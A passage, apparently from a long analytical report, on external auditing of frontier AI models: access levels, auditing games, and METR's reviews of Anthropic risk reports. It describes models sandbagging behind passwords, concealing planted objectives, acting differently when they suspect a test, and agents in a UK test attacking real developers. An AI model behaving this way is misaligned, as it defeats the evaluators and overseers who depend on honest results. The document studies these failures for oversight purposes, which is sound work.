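In the July incident, the guardrail that failed was the tester's own. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI was not alerted until 28 July, when it stopped all the runs within an hour. No one was watching the agents as they worked, and the alert came from general security software that detected traffic leaving through an anonymity network.

AISI pointed out that the agents never broke out of their test environment, because it had deliberately given them internet access. It also said that the tested configurations were not commercially available. This second point is less reassuring for Mythos 5 than for most models, since iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that customers invited by Anthropic get it without the safety classifiers built into the public model, Fable 5.

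The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and introduced tighter control of internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of how it designs tests. By 1 October it could resume most of the work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It also scanned around 40,000 old transcripts for anything it had missed, iTnews reported in August. Anthropic ran a similar search after four incidents in which an evaluation partner had told Claude that it had no internet access and then connected it by mistake. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and the search found no further cases as serious.

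AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This makes audits harder, because the tests that reveal most about a dangerous model remove its filters and give it realistic tools, which also makes them the most likely to hurt someone. Full simulation avoids the danger, but a model may notice it, as with Astra. A reasonable compromise is to run the widest search in simulation and use a live connection only for questions that simulation cannot answer, with a short list of permitted addresses and a person who can stop the run. An audit contract should also settle who warns outsiders if something escapes, as AISI had to warn GitHub, which hosted the attacked project.

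### When auditors judge their own advice

AISI investigated the July incident, which its own choices had helped to cause, and its October report deals mainly with the model's part in it. Anthropic, which published a parallel assessment, was examining its own product. Both are less independent than they would be in an ordinary audit, which supports AISI's decision to give METR the transcripts for a separate review.

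A milder version of the problem arises whenever an auditor recommends a guardrail and later tests it, because if the guardrail fails, the auditor's advice was wrong too. The institutes are exposed to this because their work with developers, as AISI describes it, is meant both to inform governments about AI's risks and to help the companies strengthen their systems. A team that has spent a year improving a classifier may find it hard to report that the classifier is still inadequate.

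Financial auditors call this a self-review threat, the danger that accountants will not properly evaluate their own earlier judgements or work. Their international code of ethics bars a firm that audits a listed company or other public interest entity from selling it any other service that might create such a threat. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 prohibits auditors of listed companies from keeping their clients' books or designing their financial information systems, among other services.

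But the international code does allow auditors to make recommendations about matters that come up during the audit, provided that they do not take over management's decisions. For example, they can point out that one employee both approves and pays invoices and recommend that the client divide the two tasks, but they cannot design a new payment system and then certify it.

Applied to AI, this rule would let an auditor report that a filter misses a class of requests and specify what a fix must achieve, including how many legitimate requests it may refuse. The developer would design and build the fix. The objection is therefore strong if the auditor writes the filter, but fairly weak if the auditor only sets the requirement.

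The boundary is less clear than in accounting, though. If a red team hands over 200 successful attacks, the company may train its new filter on them. The team would then have built part of the guardrail without writing any code, and a retest with the same attacks would prove very little.

The simplest safeguard is to fix the pass mark before the repair is made, so that nobody can lower it afterwards. A different team at the same firm could do the retest, although both teams would share an employer and a client. A separate organisation would be better, but it would first have to learn the system. Anthropic found that outside teams uncovered more complex vulnerabilities when they worked with its systems over a long period. There are also too few qualified testers to assign a second team to every repair.

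It seems sensible to divide the retesting by severity. The original auditor can check whether a known exploit still works, since that requires little judgement. Deciding whether a serious weakness is now acceptably rare requires more, so a second organisation should design its own attacks and sign the conclusion, with the first team available to explain what it found. The report should name whoever proposed the guardrail, so that readers can tell whether the same people also evaluated it.

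## How much access auditors need and what each degree of it reveals

An auditor who can see a filter's scores learns far more about a guardrail than one who sees only refusals, but few outsiders have had that access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argued that this lack of access badly weakens audits. Black-box methods had proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. A tester who never types the trigger sees an ordinary model. Casper and colleagues, who wrote the paper, also thought that technical, legal and physical safeguards could give auditors deeper access without endangering the weights.

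Since then, researchers have run controlled tests in which one team hides a flaw in a model and another looks for it. The results support part of the argument, but they show that deeper access can mislead an auditor and that some kinds of access matter much more than others.

### Model, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, including Casper, 2026) separates three things that people tend to lump together as "access": what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. The paper covers tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, not audits of whole companies.

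For the model itself, they use the familiar categories of black-box, grey-box and white-box access but define them in a slightly unusual way. Raw reasoning traces, helpful-only versions and the ability to switch off filters all count as black-box access, because the evaluator still sees only text that the model produces. Grey-box access adds log-probabilities, some internal data and retraining on the evaluator's own examples. White-box access adds full control over the model's internal states and over what retraining rewards. "Black-box testing" can therefore mean anything from typing into the public app to questioning a model without safeguards while reading its reasoning.

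The information falls into four groups: training data, the deployed set-up, the company's own test results, and its safeguards. A company can disclose each in more or less detail. OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which is close to the least a company can disclose about its own tests. A fuller disclosure would describe the methods, sample sizes and margins of error. Only complete reports and transcripts would let an evaluator notice that a model had failed a dangerous task because the company's testers gave it a broken tool.

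Time is the simplest of the three and often the scarcest. With one to three weeks, evaluators can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they have to rely on existing tests and cannot fix ones that break. The European code of practice, which asks for "appropriate" access, treats at least 20 business days as enough for most evaluations. AISI and Apollo had about a week at most with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, half the European figure. But longer testing takes up the company's staff and can delay a release, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the evaluators end up describing a version nobody will use.

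A company that limits auditors' model access, information or time can partly make up for it by giving more of another, but Charnock and colleagues don't think the three are interchangeable. Evaluators with five days cannot read a thousand pages of documents, and even a full description of the training data would not make a backdoor easy to find by testing the model only from the outside.

### What each kind of access adds

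A model writes one token at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible token. An evaluator with access to the logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities, can calculate how likely a reply is without having to sample it. Suppose a dangerous reply would begin with three tokens whose probabilities, each given the tokens before it, are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.02. Their product is 0.001, so the model would begin this way about once in 1,000 tries. An evaluator who could only sample replies would need about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

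The calculation covers only one exact wording, and a model can usually express the same thing in many ways, so the method works best where the answer is short, as in a multiple-choice test. It still helps evaluators who are short of time, because they need fewer samples to reach a statistically sound result.

Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes text. An evaluator can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations and flags a state such as deception. Evaluators can also steer a model by adding a pattern to its activations that strengthens or weakens such a state. Both methods can uncover things that never appear in the model's text. But the evaluator has to work out what a pattern means, and a wrong guess can produce a confident false alarm.

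Fine-tuning is further training on examples the evaluator chooses. It can bring out abilities that no prompt will, and it shows what a thief or a customer could make the model do. This makes it one of the best ways to estimate a model's worst case.

Helpful-only models, which are trained not to refuse requests, help auditors distinguish refusal from inability, but imperfectly. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn that training a model to stop refusing may accidentally teach it to hide its abilities by underperforming, which is called sandbagging. A helpful-only model that fails a chemistry test may lack the knowledge, or it may be giving wrong answers where it would previously have refused.

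Raw reasoning traces can sometimes settle that question, as when METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol looking for hidden tests. They are easy to provide and take no special skill to read. But a model does not necessarily write down everything that affects its answer, and a company may show outsiders only a summary.

### The three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels, which are separate from the AAL scale for audit conclusions.

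| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Outputs and raw reasoning; snapshots from training; helpful-only version; filters on or off | Adds log-probabilities, filter scores, sampling settings and fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Adds full activations and gradients (the signals that guide training), custom training goals and direct access to filters |
| Information | System prompt and tools; topics included in or left out of training; design and performance of safeguards; company's assertions about its own tests | Adds tool configurations and a detailed account of the company's test methods | Adds the make-up of the training data, full test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds and staff access rules |
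| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Methods it permits | Prompting, jailbreaking, comparing guarded and unguarded versions | Precise estimates of rare answers; drawing out abilities by retraining; targeted attacks on filters | Probes, steering and attacks on internal states; checking company results against transcripts |
| Errors it leaves | Backdoors; abilities that no prompt brings out; results that depend on the tester's choice of prompts | Tendencies visible only in internal states; surprises in the training data; test flaws that a description hides | Misread internal signals; facts the company has not recorded or disclosed |
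| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

The access levels differ little in the time they give evaluators. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as leaving too little time to rerun tests or design new ones, but its minimum is 20 days, the same as AL2's. In practice, many evaluators with AL1's tools have had much less time than that. As of January 2026, no frontier company appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days.

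Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach". This seems right, since companies have already supplied most of its parts at one time or another. OpenAI has offered fine-tuning and log-probabilities, and the government institutes received classifier scores in 2025. White-box access was more speculative in January because no outside evaluator had piloted it on a closed model.

### A planted objective and four teams

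*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) reports the best-known controlled test of access. The test was an auditing game, in which a red team plants a flaw in a model and blue teams look for it without knowing what it is. The red team trained a language model to exploit the known biases of a reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. A model with this objective writes answers that score well even when they aren't what the user wants. The red team also trained the model not to reveal the objective.

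Between them, the four blue teams could use behavioural tests, interpretability tools that read the model's internals, and searches of the training data. Three teams found the objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, their success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without the data failed.

Only one team was in that position, and it might have failed for some other reason, so the comparison is suggestive at best. AL2 gives evaluators no more information about training data than AL1 does, and Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that had disclosed more than this. The access that seems to have helped most in the game is therefore among the least available in real evaluations. Companies have a reason to withhold it, because competitors could copy the way they choose and filter data. AL3 lets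 auditors search the data without taking it away, which would address much of that concern.

### Games with deliberate underperformance

The UK AI Security Institute's game was harder because the blue team also had to identify the models that had nothing wrong with them. Taylor and colleagues had a red team of three or four people prepare five models. Two were sandbaggers, which did worse on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password. Each sandbagger had to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password, which showed that it still had the ability. The other three models did not sandbag. The red team could give any of the five a harmless quirk, such as switching languages, to make the sandbaggers harder to identify.

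The blue team, also three or four people, first had 160 person-hours, about a working week for a team of four. It could read transcripts, vary the prompts and train probes on the models' activations, but it could not retrain the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbaggers, which concealed what they could do, and wrongly flagged all three sound models as sandbaggers.

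Reading outputs failed because the red team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, so their deliberate mistakes looked like genuine ones. The probes did better and flagged deception in one sandbagger on many tasks, but they also reacted to the harmless habits. AL3-style access therefore gave the auditing team better evidence, but the team struggled to tell which signals to trust and could not know that this evidence was better.

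In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. Training on a single correct example from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, and the team identified the one it had missed. But the same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. The team finished with two correct out of five, which was still worse than chance.

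The final score understates how useful the method is to an auditor who mainly wants to know how dangerous a model could be. Such an auditor does not have to decide whether the model was sandbagging. They can train it on a correct example, measure what it can do afterwards, and treat that as its ability. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this for now, and it needs only the fine-tuning that AL2 already includes. However, the example has to come from the same kind of task, because training on other tasks did not work, and for some dangerous tasks an auditor may have no correct answer to show.

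More time might not have helped the blue team win either. After the game, both teams tried further methods, now knowing the answers, including other ways of reading the models' internals. Some looked promising, but Taylor and colleagues found no strong evidence that the blue team would have won with them.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Auditing games with human players are slow, and nobody can replay one after learning the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor instead, which let them run more than 11,000 searches. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours included flattering users and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The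 researchers then taught every model not to admit to its behaviour, with either milder or stronger training.

The auditing agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any of them was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. In each, a second model wrote a wide range of unusual prompts for the target, and the agent read the responses.

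White-box tools had a more mixed record. On the easiest group of models, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained more strongly against confessing, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points compared with chat alone. The worst tool, steering meant to make the target more honest, cut overall success to 22.3%. Steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

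The study gives only limited support to the conclusion that auditors can do without white-box access. In one case, the agent found a model's scepticism about AI regulation in one of 16 searches using chat. It succeeded in eight with a tool that breaks activations into recognisable features, and in 14 with another that describes activations in plain language. Two of the black-box tools did slightly better, with 15 each. None of the white-box tools helped with a model that praised only Anthropic's researchers, but with one black-box tool the agent found this behaviour in nearly every search.

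The agent also used its tools poorly. When it had the basic version of what became the best tool, it used that version in only a third of its searches. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the white-box readings several times before the agent could use them, and they expect the gap between good tools and good results to narrow as agents improve. A specialist with a month to study one model might get far more from its activations than Haiku did.

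Even the black-box tools needed more access than a customer has. They required control over the exact text the model received, including the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Chat products don't ordinarily allow this, and Charnock and colleagues don't include it in their list of kinds of access. An auditor negotiating a contract should probably ask for it explicitly, since it requires little from the developer and helped more in these tests than access to the model's internals.

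### Why planted flaws are a poor guide to natural ones

Researchers plant flaws in models so they can check an auditor's findings against a known answer. Nobody has a list of the flaws that occur naturally in a frontier model.

Planting a flaw through narrow retraining can make it unrealistically easy to find, because the retraining changes a small, readable part of the model's internals. A tendency that emerges over months of ordinary training may be much more diffuse. Every model in AuditBench also has a planted behaviour, so auditors know there is something to find, and the benchmark cannot measure how often a tool would flag a sound model as flawed. Taylor and colleagues' game could measure this false-positive rate, which was three out of three in its first phase.

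False alarms matter more in real audits, where serious hidden flaws may be rare. Suppose five models in 100 have such a flaw, and an audit flags 80% of these but also 20% of the sound models. It would flag four flawed models and 19 sound ones, so more than four in five of its flags would be wrong, and a developer would soon learn to ignore them.

In other ways, planting a flaw makes it harder to find than a natural one. The red teams trained their models to conceal the flaw, as a dishonest developer might, but an accidental flaw would not come with such training. A password also lets a model sandbag without reasoning about its situation, whereas a naturally sandbagging model would have to do that reasoning, which might appear in its traces. However, a naturally sandbagging model might also adapt and resist retraining, in which case the one-example remedy would be less effective than it appeared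 in the game.

These results are not reliable estimates of detection rates, because the sandbagging games involved ten models and a single blue team, and AuditBench's main results come from one base model. They are much more useful for ranking methods and identifying ones that fail than for helping a regulator estimate how likely an audit is to succeed. Jordan Taylor, the sandbagging study's first author, personally thinks auditors can usually find hidden goals that someone designed into a model and that the model is aware of having, but that auditors may be playing on "easy-mode" compared with what is to come.

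### When the model adapts to whoever is asking

One AuditBench model praised only Anthropic's researchers. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues), published by the research group Transluce in August 2026, tested whether frontier models also treat people differently according to who they are. This is closely related to evaluation awareness, since a model that recognises a safety researcher has good evidence that it is being tested.

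Claude received 280 user identities, mostly through an email address and a short note like those the software keeps about its users. The identities fell into four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented colleagues of theirs, celebrities from outside AI, and ordinary Americans. For each identity, Claude predicted its own behaviour in dilemmas, estimated its chances of solving hard problems, graded answers, and responded to borderline harmful requests. The user's identity was irrelevant to all of these tasks.

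The average effects were small. With well-known people in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and it graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. The shifts were much larger for some individuals. Claude was 7.3 percentage points less likely than average to treat borderline requests as suspicious when they came from Amanda Askell, who leads its character training at Anthropic, and 14 percentage points more likely when they came from the linguist Emily Bender. Two red-teamers sending the same requests under those names would form quite different impressions of Claude's guardrails.

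Of 24 models from six families, 22 reported less confidence in their own behaviour to Askell than to ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. Zhong and colleagues did not find these shifts obviously harmful. They are more worried that such shifts could lead to other behaviour, such as a model underperforming only for people it recognises as evaluators.

Reading the model's reasoning would rarely have revealed any of this. In the main experiment, Claude's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 1.5% of trials and a recognisable user in 0.84%. Only summaries of the reasoning were available for these models, so the raw traces might contain more such remarks. In the comparison across models, however, these remarks were much rarer in most newer models, while the changes in behaviour persisted.

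Part of the remedy requires no access to the weights. An auditor can run the same test under a known evaluator's address and under several ordinary ones, and report the difference. The developer only has to let auditors use accounts that don't identify them.

### Models that suspect a test

Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected it was being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. Anthropic took this as an urgent sign that its tests needed to be more realistic. In January 2026, Apollo had access to early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and found no egregious misalignment. But the model talked about being tested so often that Apollo did not consider its results much evidence for or against misalignment, according to a passage of the system card quoted by Ivanov.

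UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents results from the institute's pre-release testing of models. In 96% of runs in one such test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). UK AISI's accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), finds that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

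It is alarming that a model wonders whether it is being tested in 96% of evaluations, but auditors also need to know how often it does so in real work. If the rate there is 2%, the model can tell the two apart, and its good behaviour in an evaluation may mean very little. If the rate is 96% in both, it cannot, and an auditor could trust its results somewhat more. The figure also does not show whether the suspicion changed the model's behaviour.

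Two independent writers looked at that last question in November, soon after the model came out. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discussed a result from the Mythos 5.2 system card. Anthropic had used interpretability tools to review transcripts of its automated behaviour tests. In 43% of them, a judging model linked internal signs of test awareness to a real choice that Mythos made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complained that the card gave little or no estimate of whether test awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

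peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a simpler experiment on Anthropic's public model, using a task that tempts a model to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same sentence had hardly affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single artificial task. The model may also have been somewhat suspicious without the sentence, in which case the true effect would be larger. Still, an outsider measured the size and direction of the effect in a few days without any access to the model's internals.

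### Apollo's case for white-box access

Apollo Research thinks evaluators now need access to a model's internals. Its paper with AVERI, *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026), argues that outsiders should assume evaluation awareness is always present and always affects black-box test results. The paper is mainly concerned with loss of control, where the worst case is a deceptive model that behaves well until it is deployed.

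Apollo argues that evaluators need to detect when a model suspects a test without saying so, and then find out how it behaves without that suspicion. On the first point, it cites Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview. The model mentioned a test in 0.8% of cases, while probes and a tool that puts activations into words found signs of awareness in 6.5%. Another Anthropic tool found such signs in 16% of cases where the model had not mentioned a test.

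Apollo describes an experiment with OpenAI in which researchers edited the o3 model's reasoning as it worked. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. When Anthropic weakened the internal patterns linked to test awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour also became somewhat more common.

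Apollo therefore recommends that outside evaluators at least be able to see the model's raw reasoning and activations, fine-tune it, test versions with fewer safeguards and use all relevant tools. It also recommends that if a company can turn down a model's test awareness for its own evaluations, outsiders should have the same control. More generally, it says outsiders should get whatever access the company's own testers relied on, unless the company can show that outsiders don't need it.

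This last demand is the most persuasive, because the company has already built the tools and judged them necessary. If Anthropic does not fully trust a test of Mythos until it has suppressed the model's suspicion that it is being tested, it can hardly expect an outsider to sign off without doing the same. Apollo sells evaluations and AVERI promotes audits, so both have an interest here, but the experiments they cite came mostly from the developers, which have no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

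### Whether deeper access cures the problem

There is good evidence that deeper access reveals more of a model's awareness that it is being tested, but weaker evidence that such access lets auditors remove that awareness cleanly. The o3 experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which ordinary customers cannot do, but it did not require access to activations. It therefore supports something like AL2 with an editing tool more than it supports full AL3.

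Steering can also create the behaviour it seems to uncover. In AuditBench, models steered towards honesty reported faults they didn't have. If a model misbehaves more after someone suppresses its awareness of being tested, the increase may come partly from its true tendencies and partly from the interference. An evaluator can try to separate these by adding a random pattern of the same strength to the model's activations and checking whether behaviour worsens by as much.

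Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, investigated whether frontier models can detect when someone has inserted or altered their earlier messages. Many safety tests depend on such edits. A model that can detect and act on them might treat them as proof of a test, so an evaluator who edits text to remove one clue would introduce another.

Evaluators also can't apply the same correction for test awareness to every model. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, a study of open reasoning models, located test awareness in the models' activations and steered it up and down. This significantly affected how safely the models behaved, but the effect differed between models. An auditor would have to measure it for each model, which would take up some of the limited time available for an audit.

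White-box access therefore lets auditors estimate how far evaluation awareness distorts a result, but it doesn't ensure that the model believes it is in real use. A careful auditor would combine several imperfect methods: realistic tasks, ordinary identities, the same task with and without a statement that it is a test, and steering where the developer allows it. If the misbehaviour rate stays near zero with all of them, the clean result deserves some trust. If it jumps with one, the auditor should report the highest credible figure rather than the average.

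Findings of bad behaviour need less of this care, as Järviniemi and colleagues advised after the July incident. Evaluation awareness mostly undermines reassuring results, which are the ones a developer wants an auditor to confirm.

### Looking inside without taking anything away

Developers' main objection to giving auditors this access is security. An expert can use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design, which competitors would like to know. Access to activations and gradients makes reverse engineering easier still. An evaluator who tests a filter closely ends up with a list of its weak points, and a dishonest one could use a helpful-only model for a real attack. Evaluators who work for several companies may also carry know-how from one to another without meaning to, a risk that access controls can't remove.

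Restricted interfaces address much of the security risk of giving evaluators access to a model's weights. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and the evaluator sends instructions, such as to run a certain probe on 500 prompts and return the scores. The developer can log every request, limit each evaluator to what the job needs, and close accounts automatically when the job ends. But evaluators can only run the operations the interface supports. An evaluator who thinks of a new test partway through must ask the developer to add it, and the developer might take a week or refuse.

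Working on the premises is more flexible. Banks, drug makers and other regulated firms already receive inspectors in supervised rooms, with equipment that cannot connect to outside networks. METR and Redwood Research did something similar during their six days at OpenAI. The main burden is staff time, since someone has to prepare the room, screen the visitors and answer their questions. The company can also watch what its visitors look at, and would learn a lot from that if it wanted to prepare for the next test.

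Secure enclaves could in principle protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's questions. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer in which a program can run on data that even the machine's owner cannot read. The developer puts in the model, the evaluator puts in the questions, and only the agreed results come out. This would also keep the test questions from leaking into future training data, a problem that has spoiled many benchmarks.

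After pilots on small systems, evaluators have used OpenMined's PySyft software to put secret questions to a Gemini model. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once, and that such privacy tools need to become easier to operate and more efficient on large computations. Retraining a frontier model inside an enclave would be much more demanding. An enclave that releases only a score is also of little use for exploit analysis.

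The security objection to AL2 looks weak. Companies have already shared most of what AL2 includes, and contracts, logs and restricted interfaces manage the remaining risk reasonably well. The objection to AL3 is stronger, and on-site work is currently a more realistic answer to it than cryptography. Apollo expects isolated test environments to make white-box access safe, but leaves the technical details to researchers.

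### People and documents

The access levels consist almost entirely of files, numbers and controls over the model. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, argues that auditors need people more than documents. For example, a test report may record that a model failed a biology task, while the engineer who ran the test remembers that the search tool was down that afternoon. An auditor wouldn't think to ask for a document about the outage, and quite possibly nobody wrote one.

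The controlled tests give some indirect support for letting auditors talk to a developer's engineers. In the sandbagging game, the blue team had plenty of data but could not tell which of it to believe. A few honest answers from the people who trained the models would have ended the game in minutes, so the rules kept the teams apart. Real auditors face no such rule, and talking to engineers does not put the model weights at risk.

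Employees can be wrong, and a company can coach them or choose the ones who will say the right things, so documents are still better evidence. Auditors should probably ask first and then check. If an engineer mentions the broken search tool, for example, the auditor can look at that afternoon's logs. For this to work, auditors must be able to choose whom they speak to and speak to them without a manager in the room.

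## Model or whole company: what company-level assessments have found

In a LessWrong post, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research separates two jobs that people often lump together as third-party assessment. One is producing facts, for example by testing whether a model can plan a cyberattack. The other is analysing evidence, or judging whether the available facts support a conclusion about risk. METR produced facts when it timed GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks. Since 2025 it has also analysed evidence, mostly by reviewing Anthropic's reports on its own risks.

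Shlegeris finds it odd that proposals such as Brundage and colleagues' combine the two, because the two require different skills. He expects outsiders to produce only a small share of the facts that matter, with companies supplying the rest. The person who judges the whole case would then receive most of the evidence indirectly, and would gain little from sharing an employer with the people who try to break into the company's network.

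### Conclusions that rest on private evidence

An assessor who sees confidential material has to decide how much of the conclusion may depend on it. Shlegeris calls a report "evidence-laundering" if its conclusion relies on facts it doesn't state, though he doesn't mean this as an insult. This is different from publishing a fact that readers cannot check. If an assessor writes that a company's monitor missed three of 50 planted attacks, readers have to trust that the assessor is not lying, but if the assessor writes only that the monitoring is adequate, they also have to trust the assessor's judgement. Sometimes the confidential material is the assessor's own, as when a government institute publishes a score but keeps its questions about weapons private.

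Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, wants assessors to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Companies find it socially and legally difficult to share safety methods privately with competitors, so they learn about each other's work mainly from what is public. Outside scientists, who gain less from fast progress than employees do, could help set standards if they knew more. Publication would also help readers distinguish a competent evaluator from one that is merely friendly to the company. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify or disprove, so producing better evidence should come first.

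Cotra thinks METR came fairly close to this ideal in its report on the Hugging Face break-in. METR left out its prompts and code, but she believes a careful reader can interpret the events about as well as she can. Incidents are probably the easiest case, because describing how agents misbehaved reveals few trade secrets. Evidence about how a company trains its models, or how quickly they improve, is much more valuable to a competitor.

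### Anthropic's sabotage reports

In August 2025 Anthropic gave METR a draft report on sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by a misaligned model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The company argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of this. It considered nine ways sabotage could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received the unredacted draft of the report, a critique of it by another Anthropic team, samples of test data, and the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's autonomy. Outside evaluators had usually received a model to test. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions on which its conclusions would depend. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions in its reasoning,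 because a model trained that way might learn to leave them out while still acting on them.

Anthropic first answered that any training pressure on the reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later discussed the problem publicly in the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5. This is probably the best result of any of these reviews. Testing the released model could not have uncovered the problem, because the relevant facts were in Anthropic's training records and the company's first answer was wrong.

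METR had less success checking Anthropic's other answers. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses, and Anthropic issued an open call for volunteers. By publication METR had interviewed one person, whose account was broadly consistent with those responses. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

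METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might have misaligned habits so ingrained that it would not need to spell them out in its reasoning. In that case, finding no signs of misalignment in its reasoning or tests would be weaker evidence than Anthropic supposed. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant and nine minor issues, as Anthropic had fixed many of the faults in its report. METR says Anthropic's check before publication did not change the review's conclusions or tone, but a reader with only the final version cannot confirm this.

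In 2026 METR dealt with that problem by publishing two versions of its reviews. METR (2026) reviewed both the 11 February version of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's 3 March revision, and advised readers to rely on its review of the earlier version. Readers can therefore see what METR objected to before Anthropic responded. METR saw five passages missing from the public report and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

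METR again agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it found several of the supporting claims weak. It knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught, and it worried that the model's awareness of being tested had distorted the results. METR said its confidence rested partly on Opus 4.6 having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. No such record exists when a company uses a model only internally or is still deciding whether to release it.

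### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report also covered the danger that a model could automate research and development and so advance AI, or another risky field, faster than people could manage. The company concluded that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe in this way. In May, METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate to support that conclusion.

Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest probability employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as less than 50%. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody expected the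 model to reach the threshold, even though a 40% chance is far from a very low risk.

Five of the 16 survey participants at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) records that one of the five never directly answered the question, a fact METR learned from private correspondence with the company. METR also criticised Anthropic for following up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and for disclosing the survey's purpose to staff in its title and introduction. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

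METR also argued that the survey asked about too extreme an outcome. Models could run every experiment while people still chose the research direction, and this alone might speed up progress enormously.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests had found no such ability and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field. It distrusted the survey partly because its own controlled trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity had shown how poorly people judge that effect. Shlegeris may therefore underestimate how much experience in producing facts helps someone analyse them.

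METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey result, and wrote an updated review on that assumption. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, an answer option for probabilities under 1%, and more objective measures such as spending on research inputs. In its next Risk Report, published in August, Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

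Anthropic also disclosed in August that one of its classifiers had had a gap for eleven months, and it revised a rating for chemical and biological risk as a result. The gap was presumably already open at the time of the February report, but METR had not reviewed that report's chemical and biological sections. Even a review based on internal documents can therefore mislead readers who take it to cover the whole company.

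### Four companies at once

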